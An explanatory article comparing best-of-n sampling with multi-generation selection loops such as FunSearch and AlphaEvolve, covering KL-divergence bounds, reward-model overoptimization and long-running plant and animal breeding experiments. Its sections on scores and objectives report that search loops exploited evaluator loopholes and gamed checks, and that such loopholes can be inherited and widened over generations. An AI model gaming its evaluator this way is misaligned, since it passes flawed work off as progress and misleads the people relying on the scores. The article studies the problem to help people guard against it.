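# Cumulative selection over generations compared with best-of-n sampling

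## What distinguishes cumulative selection from picking the best of one batch?

Best-of-n sampling and cumulative selection are two ways to search for an output that scores well. In best-of-n sampling, a generator such as a large language model produces n independent outputs. An evaluator (a program, another model or a person) scores each one, and the search keeps the highest scorer and stops. Cumulative selection continues by changing the winner to make a new batch, scoring that batch, keeping the best of it, and repeating. Each cycle is a generation. The selected candidate is a parent, and the changed versions are its children.

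Best-of-n is about the simplest way to use extra computation to get a better answer. Cumulative loops take more work to build, and since 2023 researchers have used them to find new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. The difference matters to anyone deciding how to use a fixed number of model calls or worried about what strong optimization does to an imperfect score.

Cumulative selection and best-of-n sampling both need variation (candidates that differ from one another), an evaluator that scores the candidates, and a selection rule that uses the scores to decide which to keep. Cumulative selection also needs inheritance, meaning that a child must resemble its parent more than it resembles another candidate picked at random. Best-of-n has no inheritance because the search ends before any winner has children. Repeating it does not add inheritance, because the results of one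 batch do not affect what the generator produces in the next. Drawing ten batches of 100 and keeping the overall best is therefore equivalent to drawing one batch of 1,000 and keeping the best.

The biologist Richard Dawkins (1986) made this distinction in *The Blind Watchmaker*, calling the two kinds single-step and cumulative selection. Waves that sort the pebbles on a beach by size are an example of single-step selection, because they produce some order but don't build on it. Clouds break up into smaller clouds, so in a sense they have offspring. A cloud can look like a weasel by coincidence, but its fragments look no more like weasels than other clouds do, so the resemblance doesn't increase over generations.

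### The weasel program

To quantify the difference, Dawkins set a computer the task of typing one line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters and the keyboard has 27 symbols (26 capital letters and a space), so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10^40. Dawkins estimated that a program would need about a million million million million million years to produce the line if it typed 28 random characters at a time and started afresh after each failure.

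His second program also begins with a random string. It copies the string many times with occasional random errors, picks the copy that most resembles the target, however slight the resemblance, and breeds the next generation from that copy. The first run still looked like gibberish after 10 generations. It was readable by 30, one letter short at 40, and matched the target at 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour in BASIC, and a rewrite in a faster language took 11 seconds.

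Dawkins gives neither the number of copies per generation nor the error rate, so his run lengths don't show how many strings were tried. But the expected number is easy to work out for a simpler version, in which every letter starts wrong and each try retypes one randomly chosen position with a random symbol, keeping the result unless it is worse. When k letters are still wrong, a try fixes one of them with probability (k/28) × (1/27), so the expected wait for the next correct letter is 756/k tries. Summing the waits from k = 28 down to k = 1 gives 756 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28), or about 2,970 tries. Best-of-n with 2,970 random strings would most likely return a phrase with six letters right.

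Both programs type at random, but the loop keeps the letters it gets right. The blind typist has to get all 28 letters right in the same attempt, which means multiplying the odds for each letter, while the loop can get them one at a time, so its total wait is only the sum of the waits for each letter.

Dawkins himself pointed out one way the example favors the loop. The program compares every string with a distant, fixed target, whereas natural selection has no target and acts only on survival and reproduction in the present. Engineers face a slightly different problem. They do have goals, but if they could write the finished answer into the evaluator, they would have no reason to search for it. They can often write a check that scores proposed solutions instead. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023)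 restrict their method to such problems, where scoring a proposed solution is quick even though finding a good one is hard.

The weasel program benefits even more from its scoring rule, which gives credit for each correct letter whatever the other 27 are, so a path of small improvements leads from any string to the target. If the rule gave 1 to the complete phrase and 0 to everything else, all the copies in a generation would tie until one matched the phrase by chance, and the choice of parent would be arbitrary. The program therefore shows how much inheritance can add when small improvements lead to the target, but not how many real problems are like that.

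### What a pipeline can inherit

An AI system can pass a finished solution, the generator's weights, or a partial output from one generation to the next.

FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, Google DeepMind) pairs a frozen language model, whose weights never change, with an evaluator program. It keeps a database of working programs. For each new prompt, it picks two of them, favouring high scorers, puts them in order of score, and has the model write the next in the series. The selected programs are carried into the next generation as text in the prompt. The paper's main experiments used on the order of a million samples, and one result was a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line (a "cap set"), larger than any known before.

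*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduces cumulative selection to little more than inheritance. It compares two methods that start from a program x₀ and use a frozen model, which proposes edits from a distribution p(· | x) when its prompt contains program x. The memoryless method, which the paper calls repeated sampling, draws every candidate from p(· | x₀). In each round, Hill Sampling draws N candidates from p(· | xₜ), where xₜ is the best program so far, and replaces xₜ with the best of the N if it scores at least as high. It keeps no archive and does not mix parents. The two methods can use the same model, evaluator and number of model calls, so comparing them is a good way to measure what inheritance contributes.

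Self-refinement, where a model criticizes and then rewrites its own draft, also passes a solution from one step to the next. It counts as cumulative selection only if something compares the drafts and keeps the better one. If the model always continues from its latest draft, even when that draft is worse than the one before, there is inheritance but no selection.

A developer can instead carry selection forward through the model's weights, by sampling many outputs, training the model to produce outputs like the best ones, and sampling again from the trained model. The winners themselves don't stay in the prompt, but the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like them, and this tendency can carry over to prompts the developer never used. Beck and colleagues describe two systems that combine weight updates with program search: EvoTune, which updates the model by reinforcement learning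 on solutions from an evolutionary search, and TTT-Discover, which adapts the model during the search itself. In Beck and colleagues' own trials of a different weight-updating method, the updates often raised the average score of the outputs but lowered the best score, which is the one that matters for discovery.

In block-by-block selection, a model writes several candidates for the next sentence or paragraph, an evaluator scores them, and the model continues from the best. Each continuation inherits the earlier text word for word, so later rounds can build on an early block but cannot repair it. The evaluator also has to judge an unfinished text by what it is likely to become.

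A system can use more than one kind of inheritance at once. AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, usually evolves programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than the object itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that each new search program gets a fixed time budget (say, 100 seconds) and starts from the best object that any earlier program found, so both the code and the object descend from earlier versions. The final object often comes from a sequence of quite different programs, with early ones searching broadly and later ones refining the result.

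### One cycle of an AlphaEvolve-style loop

Before the loop in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) starts, the user supplies a complete but possibly crude program, with comments marking the parts that the system may change. The user also supplies an evaluation function that takes a program and returns one or more numbers, with higher being better. The paper's example is a program that trains an image classifier.

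1. The controller draws a parent program from the database, along with a few other past programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt. The one in the illustration contains an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, the parent with 86.2%, and a request for a new idea to improve the code.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place. In the illustration the edits enlarge the network from three blocks to six and swap the training algorithm for a variant that penalizes large weights.
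4. The controller applies the edits to the parent, and the result is the child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. To save computation the user can set tests of increasing difficulty, so that a weak child fails early and cheaply.
6. The child goes into the database with its scores, where a later cycle can draw it as a parent.

*AgentDiscover (2026)* names four parts of this process: a search algorithm chooses past candidates, a proposer writes a new one, an evaluator scores it, and an archive records the result. New candidates inherit from earlier ones through the archive and the prompt. If the search algorithm always chose the original program and the prompt included no others, the same models would make the same number of calls and the same evaluator would score the same number of children, but the system would be a needlessly complex form of best-of-n sampling.

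Selection in these systems discards less than in the weasel program, which keeps only one string each generation. AlphaEvolve's database tries to keep a variety of good programs as well as the very best. FunSearch divides its population into islands that evolve separately. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restocks each one with a copy of a leading program from a surviving island. Both systems run many cycles at once, so they have no distinct generations, and it is more useful to count the steps in a line of descent. In the matrix-multiplication work, the changes that Novikov and colleagues show took 15 mutations to accumulate. The work produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, when the best method of its kind had needed 49 for 56 years. A long lineage suggests that cumulative selection helped, but showing that fresh draws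 would have failed requires a comparison using the same amount of compute.

Variation also differs from that in the weasel program. Dawkins's copying errors were blind, whereas a language model reads the parent's code and scores (and any advice from the user) before it proposes a change. A model that already knows much about the problem may reach in one draw a point that a blind mutator would need hundreds of steps to reach, and the better the single draw, the less inheritance can add. FunSearch's variation was close to blind. One of its researchers, in *AI Finds A Way (2026)*, recalled that the models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the cap set problem, and attributed the system's creativity to "hill climbing in the code space". This is only a recollection, but it fits Novikov and colleagues' report that FunSearch used millions of model samples, while thousands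 suffice for AlphaEvolve, which runs on much stronger models.

### The score and the true objective

In the weasel program, the score measures exactly what the designers want, which is a match to the target phrase. In other searches, the evaluator's score is a proxy for what the designers want, called the true objective, and the two can differ. The search has overoptimized when selection keeps raising the score while performance on the true objective stops improving or gets worse.

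Even in mathematics, which ought to be the safe case, programs can take advantage of flaws in their evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in several of their set-ups. Some constraints had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the evaluator could test them only at a finite set of points, so a function that dipped below zero between those points would pass. Beck and colleagues also had to add checks to their evaluators after they observed programs gaming them. Writing down the true objective is slow even for experts. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)*, a study of AlphaEvolve's users, subject experts spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions.

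Cumulative selection can pass a loophole from one generation to the next. A flawed output may win in best-of-n, but no later candidates are built from it. In a loop, the flawed output becomes a parent, and its children start with the loophole already in their code and can widen it. A lucky score can also persist. Hill Sampling never re-runs its current best program, so if that program contains randomness and had one lucky run, every later candidate is compared with that score. Because the recorded best score cannot fall, its steady rise is weak evidence that the programs are getting better.

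Researchers usually measure how strongly a search has optimised against its evaluator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let Q be the base distribution of outputs, before any selection, and P the distribution of outputs that the whole search returns. The divergence is the average, over outputs x drawn from P, of log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when selection has changed nothing, and it grows as the search favours outputs that the generator would rarely have produced unaided. Logarithms to base 2 give the divergence in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one bit equal to about 0.69 nats. Restricting the output to the top half of the base distribution gives a divergence of one bit, and restricting it to the top quarter gives two. A weasel program that always ends on its target has moved log₂(27^28), or about 133 bits (92 nats), away from random typing. A program that always printed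 the same 28-character line of gibberish would have moved exactly as far, because KL divergence measures distance from the base distribution and not whether the output was wanted.

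## How much can one round of best-of-n achieve?

If the scores of a generator's outputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 independent outputs scores 1.54σ above the mean on average. The best of 100 scores 2.51σ above it, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24σ above it. The gain is proportional to σ, so if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the best of 1,000 will be barely better than the first.

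### The best score in a batch

If scores are measured in units of σ from the mean, and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, then the largest of n draws falls below x with probability Φ(x)^n, because all n draws must fall below x. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, n·Φ(x)^(n−1)·φ(x), where φ is the bell curve, and the expected maximum is the integral of x times this density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of the integral, which also covers the second-best draw and every lower rank. Computers evaluate the integral numerically. For quick estimates of the expected maximum, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4 for batches of up to 100 million in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

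A simpler expression, σ√(2 ln n), is an upper bound on the expected maximum when the mean score is zero. For any positive λ, e^(λ·max) cannot exceed the sum of e^(λ·score) over all n draws, and for normal scores that sum averages n·e^(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln n)/λ + λσ²/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). For 1,000 draws it is 3.72σ, somewhat above the actual expected maximum of 3.24σ.

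Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the best score than the one before. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds 0.97σ, going to 1,000 adds another 0.73σ, and going to 10,000 adds another 0.61σ. The best of n usually lies near the score that one output in n exceeds, and the share of outputs above a high score x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2σ²). Multiplying n by ten therefore raises x² by a roughly fixed amount, about 4.6σ², so x itself rises by less each time. Doubling the gain from 100 draws would take about two million draws.

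All of this depends on the upper tail of the distribution, so the normal assumption needs to hold only there. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that scores collected across prompts and models were often skewed in the middle but close to normal in the upper tail. With an exponential tail instead, every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the expected best score. If scores have a fixed maximum, the best score stops rising once a sample reaches it.

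### How far selection moves the output distribution

The KL divergence of best-of-n, unlike the score gain, depends only on ranks. Give each output a rank u, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The winner of a batch has a rank below u with probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). Since a single draw has density 1 everywhere, selection has multiplied the probability of outputs at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the logarithm of this multiplier, averaged over winners:

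KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

The ln n term comes from the factor n. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, and multiplying it by n−1 gives the other term. The result is 1.40 nats for 10 draws, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000, regardless of the task or the evaluator's quality.

Under the same density, the winner's average rank is n/(n+1), which is also the chance that the evaluator prefers the winner to one fresh draw. That chance is 91% at n = 10 and 99% at n = 100, so further selection soon has little effect on the win rate against the base model.

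Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln n − (n−1)/n, which researchers had for years treated as always exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

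The formula's error comes from repeated outputs. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. With 1,000 draws and no output likelier than one in 100 million, the error is at most 0.02 nats. Long answers can easily meet that condition, unlike multiple-choice answers. When outputs repeat, Beirami and colleagues get a tighter bound by averaging ln[(1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε] over many winners, where ε is the base model's probability of producing the winner. In the two-output example, this bound stays below ln 2.

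*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to infinite sets of outputs and to evaluators that give different outputs the same score. Mroueh found that the bound is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share one. A pass/fail test gives many outputs the same score, so the divergence can be well below the bound. If one output in 20 passes and the search picks at random among those that do, the divergence cannot exceed ln 20, about 3.0 nats, however large the batch.

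### The most that a given divergence can buy

Mroueh also connects divergence to score. His main result covers sub-Gaussian scores, meaning scores whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Formally, if X is the score of a base output, ln E[e^(λ(X − E[X]))] must be at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. A standard inequality then gives λ × gain − λ²σ²/2 ≤ KL, where the gain is the rise in the average score. Setting λ = gain/σ² turns this into

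gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL)

The bound applies to any way of changing the output distribution, including reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, it has ln n − (n−1)/n where the older bound has ln n, which brings it closer to what a batch achieves. The table gives both bounds and what a batch achieves for normally distributed scores, in units of σ.

| Draws | KL (nats) | Expected best score | Bound from KL | Older ceiling |
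|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 4.86 | 5.06 | 5.26 |

With 1,000 draws, the bound on the average gain is 3.44σ, and best-of-n achieves 3.24σ, or 94% of it. A method could reach the bound by shifting the whole bell curve upward without changing its width; a shift of mσ produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats. Best-of-n also narrows the curve, which adds a little divergence without raising the average. So for normal scores, a better method could improve on best-of-n only slightly at the same divergence. A larger gain requires either more divergence or a generator whose scores have a heavier upper tail. For sub-gamma scores, a class with somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

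### Outputs too rare to appear

A batch can only return something that the generator produced. An output with probability p appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. That is about 95% when p is 3/n, 63% when p is 1/n, and 1% when p is 1/(100n). Outputs much rarer than 1/n will probably not appear, however highly the evaluator would have scored them. The probability that a billion random strings would include the weasel phrase is about 1 in 10^31.

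A better evaluator cannot remove this limit. Suppose a target distribution makes some outputs up to M times as likely as the base distribution does. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that for some problems, any method that only draws from the base model and scores the draws needs on the order of M samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come close to the target's performance. This holds even if the scores are perfect. The table's 4.86σ for a million draws likewise assumes that the generator produces outputs that good about once in a million tries, which a curve fitted to the first few hundred scores cannot confirm.

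### The overoptimization curve

None of these figures depends on whether the score matches the true objective. Measuring what happens to the true objective takes many human judgments, which are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the humans. Reward models learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and their output serves as a score. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true objective. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then drew n answers from a language model, kept the one that a proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score.

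The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d = √KL and the base model's average gold score set to zero, the best-of-n results fitted

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this form after seeing batches of up to 1,000, then tested it on batches of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it held up. That makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

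The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows only as the logarithm of n, the score falls very slowly as n increases. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, the gain would not disappear until 16 nats, or about 24 million draws, assuming the curve held that far.

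Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined more slowly. More training comparisons also generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data without identifying a law for its effect. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

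Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence to produce the same rise and fall. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Their experiments used GPT-3-era models in one setting, and the gold model had the same architecture as its proxies, so the two may share errors that human judges would catch. The exact coefficients therefore matter less today than the shape of the curve.

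### When a larger batch makes the output worse

Random error in the score is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, selection then raises the true value by a fixed fraction of the rise in the score, Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)), which is one half when the variances are equal. The selected output tends to be worse than its score suggests, but a larger batch never makes it worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to strong selection picking outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

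A decline can also occur when wrong answers' scores vary more than correct answers' scores. Suppose that correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. With one answer of each kind, the correct one scores higher 71% of the time. With 27 of each, the best correct answer and the best wrong answer both score about 3 on average, and in larger batches the best wrong answer scores higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes the favorable case, where correct answers dominate the extreme scores. Accuracy then approaches 100% as the batch grows, at a speed that depends on the score distribution. An evaluator's average accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't show which case applies.

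The tail of the reward error also matters in training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. When the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty can raise true usefulness without limit. When it is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but future sources of reward may not be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three patterns for the true objective besides a rise followed by a fall: a steady rise, an immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

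How far the true gain can fall short of the score gain depends on what one knows about the evaluator. If its score is within ε of the true value for every possible output, the shortfall is at most 2ε for any batch size, according to Mroueh's analysis. Developers rarely know this much, because they can usually estimate only the average error on typical outputs, and the errors on rare outputs may be large.

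Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze that situation. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error of the score on base outputs, and compare best-of-n with some better target distribution. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough for the theorem to apply, the average true reward falls short of the target's by at most

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. C measures coverage: it is the average, over the target's outputs, of how many times likelier the target makes each one than the base model does. The first term shrinks as the batch grows, because a good output becomes more likely to appear. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as before, so the mean squared error among winners can be up to n times its value among ordinary outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, the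 second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1 at n = 10,000, where the guarantee is empty.

These are worst-case figures, and many evaluators will do better. But Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the loss does grow as √(n·ε²), apart from logarithmic factors, so a sharper proof could not rule out this growth. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method leaves one proportional to ε. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, comes within a constant factor of that optimum by limiting how much it can raise any output's probability, however many samples it draws. In their tests on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall.

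Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is inferior. They argue that reward models usually learn from comparisons, so the natural measure is the win rate, or how often people would prefer the chosen answer to one from the base model. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The conclusions differ because rare outputs can change the average reward a lot while hardly affecting the win rate. If a few very bad outputs would do serious harm, the average is the safer measure. By either measure, best-of-n can get worse when n is too large.

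Sriraman and Block propose a simple fix, which is to draw as many outputs as the budget allows and return one at random from the top 1/M. With M = 100 and 10,000 draws, the method picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring outputs. Extra draws locate the cutoff more accurately without strengthening the selection, and the performance guarantee no longer gets worse as n grows. Someone still has to choose M, and a good value depends on how wrong the evaluator is.

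Another option, soft best-of-n, picks outputs at random but favors those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests it on models that turn images and instructions into actions, with 75 candidates per choice. Larger batches had increasingly favored candidates whose scores were too high, and softer selection helped only modestly in these experiments. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding constraint violations under every type of scoring error.

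## How do gains add up over generations?

The best of 1,000 draws scores only slightly higher than the best of 100 because every draw comes from the same distribution. Cumulative selection shifts the distribution after each batch. In the simplest model, a child's score is its parent's score plus a random amount from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the best of n children becomes the next parent, each generation adds, on average, the expected maximum of n such random amounts (1.54σ for 10 children), and T generations add T times that.

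The table splits 1,000 draws in four ways. Its figures are arithmetic from the model, not measurements of any system.

| Generations | Draws per generation | Gain per generation | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.24σ |
| 10 | 100 | 2.51σ | 25.1σ |
| 100 | 10 | 1.54σ | 154σ |
| 500 | 2 | 0.56σ | 282σ |

In a single batch of 1,000 draws, the last 900 add 0.73σ. Using those 900 for nine more generations of 100 adds 22.6σ instead. The ten generations together apply about 52 bits of selection, compared with 8.5 for the single batch. Luck has little effect on the ranking, since the final score has a standard deviation of only about 18σ even with two draws per generation, where each step is noisiest.

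The essayist Gwern built the *Multi-Stage Bean Machine Visualization*, an interactive version of this comparison. Balls fall through rows of pins that knock them left or right at random, and their final positions form a bell curve. In the multi-stage version, the ball that lands farthest right sets the starting point for the next machine. For a fixed number of balls, using two per stage, and so as many stages as possible, gives the most extreme results. Under the exact normal model, three per stage do just as well, because the expected maximum of three draws is exactly 1.5 times that of two.

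If the parent competes with its children, one child per generation is better still. The loop keeps the child if it improves on the parent and otherwise draws another from the same parent. This gains 0.40σ per draw on average, or 399σ from 1,000 draws. But 1,000 steps in sequence take much longer than 10 rounds of 100 draws run in parallel, so a user short on time may still prefer large batches.

Dividing up the draws differently does not by itself raise any real score by hundreds of standard deviations. The model assumes that children inherit all of their parent's advantage, that scores contain no noise, that a change is worth the same whatever changes came before it, and that each generation brings the same amount of new variation. Each assumption can fail, and some failures reduce the gain much more than others.

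### Partial inheritance and noisy scores

If a language model rewriting an excellent draft tends to drift back toward what it usually writes, the draft's children might keep only half of its lead over the base distribution. Heritability, the share of a parent's measured advantage that its children keep on average, is then 0.5. The lead stops growing once the gain from each new batch equals what the rewriting loses. For a one-batch gain of G, the lead levels off at G/(1 − heritability).

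At a heritability of 0.5, the gain from batches of 10 levels off at 3.1σ, so 100 generations achieve less than one batch of 1,000. Batches of two level off at 1.1σ. Ten generations of 100 reach 5.0σ, the most of the four schemes, although they came third in the table. At a heritability of 0.9, ten generations of 100 reach 16.3σ, compared with 15.4σ for 100 generations of 10 and 5.6σ for 500 generations of two. When the generator keeps pulling candidates back toward a fixed starting point, small batches cannot make up the loss, even over many more generations.

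Plant and animal breeders face a milder loss. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the rule they use to predict the result of one generation of selection, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the amount by which the selected parents exceed the average of their generation. R is the response, the amount by which the next generation's average exceeds the previous one. h² is heritability, which Hill defines as the variance due to genes whose effects add up, divided by the total variance of the trait.

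A cow may give a lot of milk partly because of her genes and partly because she had good pasture. Her calves don't inherit the pasture, so they lose that part of her advantage. That loss happens only once, and later generations keep the part the calves do inherit. If the heritability, h², is 0.5, 100 generations of best-of-10 gain half of 154σ, or 77σ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores. In the drifting example, the heritability was also 0.5, but the total gain was 3.1σ because every generation lost half of everything gained since the start.

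Random error in an evaluator, like the pasture an animal grazes on, affects scores but is not inherited. As in a single batch, if noise makes up half of the variance in scores, only half of the winner's lead is real. That half accumulates over generations, so noise slows the loop but does not stall it. However, if children inherit a way to exploit a loophole in the evaluator, the points it gains count toward heritability and accumulate as real improvements do.

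*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that in an experiment in breeding maize for oil, the oil content rose by 2.2 grams per kilogram of kernel per generation over the first nine generations, with a heritability of 0.50. The ears chosen as parents must therefore have had about 4.4 grams per kilogram more oil, on average, than their generation as a whole, and their offspring kept half of that advantage.

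### When the variation runs out

Strictly, the breeder's equation predicts only the next generation. Selection changes how common each gene is, which alters the variation available for later selection, so Hill notes that an exact long-run forecast would require the effect and frequency of every gene. Geneticists usually avoid this by assuming that a trait depends on an enormous number of genes, each with a tiny effect. Barton (2022) explains in *The “New Synthesis”* that, under this infinitesimal model, the spread among siblings does not depend on their parents' trait values. This is the biological counterpart of the constant σ in the table. Tourrette and Martin (2024) note in *Singular effect of linkage on long-term genetic gain in Fisher’s infinitesimal model* that selection then settles into a constant gain per generation, provided the genes pass to offspring independently of one another.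 Real genes do not meet this condition because they lie together on chromosomes.

The weasel program departs from this model because it has only 28 "genes". Their effects are perfectly additive, but each letter fixed leaves one fewer to fix. In the version that changes one letter at a time, the first correct letter takes 27 tries on average and the last takes 756. Where changes also interact, an edit that helps one program can break another. This makes the fitness landscape rugged, and a selection loop can stop well short of the best score.

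Variation can also disappear by chance. In a small population, some genes fail to reach the next generation simply because the few individuals carrying them leave no offspring with a copy. Geneticists express the rate of loss through the effective population size, N_e, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose variation equally fast. Each generation removes a fraction 1/(2N_e) of the genetic variance that remains. If the response shrinks in proportion, the total over all generations is

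R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/2N_e) + (1 − 1/2N_e)² + …] = 2N_e × R₁

where R₁ is the response in the first generation. The geneticist Alan Robertson derived this limit in 1960. A population with an effective size of 50 can gain at most 100 times its first generation's response, and half of that total arrives within about 70 generations. Barton says that the limit fits observations remarkably well, and that it holds even when genes interact.

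Breeding from only the best individuals raises S and increases the next generation's gain, but it also lowers N_e, which reduces the limit on total gain. Hill describes breeding programs designed to balance short-term and long-term gain.

Even small populations can keep responding to selection for a long time. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* examined mice bred for long shinbones, with as few as 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation. It estimated a limit of around 90 generations, based on an effective population size of 46, and the response was still steady at generation 17. Similar mice bred for wheel running or nest building stopped improving after 20 to 25 generations, possibly because natural selection opposed further change rather than because variation had run out.

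Fruit flies reached a plateau at about the same point. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster*, after 25 generations, flies bred for resistance withstood alcohol for about 18 minutes, unselected flies for 8, and flies bred for sensitivity for 3. The difference between the two selected groups barely grew over the next 10 generations.

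Robertson's limit applies only to the variation that a population starts with. Mutation adds more each generation, typically about 0.1% of the variance that comes from the environment. This new variation accumulates until chance removes it as fast as it arrives. By Hill's figures, an effective population of 250 would maintain a heritability of one-third from mutation alone if the mutations did no other harm. Many do, so the real level is lower. Even completely uniform populations respond to selection after a delay, according to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes an experiment that started with highly inbred maize and markedly changed its flowering time within a few generations. The paper attributes the change to one existing mutation with a large effect, probably helped by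 a steady supply of new mutations.

The loop in the table keeps only one parent, so it stores no variation and all of its progress comes from new mutations. When a language model proposes the mutations, σ depends on how varied and how good its edits to the current parent are, and the hundredth parent may be harder to improve than the first.

### A century of selection for oil in maize

The longest test of accumulating gains began at the University of Illinois in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins started selecting maize for the chemical composition of its kernels. He bred separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein from one ordinary variety, Burr's White. Each year the breeders analyzed individual ears and planted seed from roughly the best fifth, most recently 12 ears out of 60. By 2005 the high-oil line had gone through 106 generations.

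*Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) reports that oil rose from 4.70% of the kernel to 7.37% in the first ten generations of selection. A table in *Illinois chemical strains* gives 13.45% for the high-oil line in 1947 and 0.76% for the low-oil line. Dudley reports 16.1% at generation 65 and 22.4% at generation 100, from trials that grew the generations side by side so that differences in weather between years do not affect the comparison.

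The total rise of 17.7 percentage points is about 43 times the standard deviation among ears in the original variety. At 60 ears a year, 100 generations is 6,000 ears, and the best of 6,000 ears from the original variety should be only 3.7 standard deviations above its average. By generation 61, the averages of the selected lines were beyond anything found in unselected maize.

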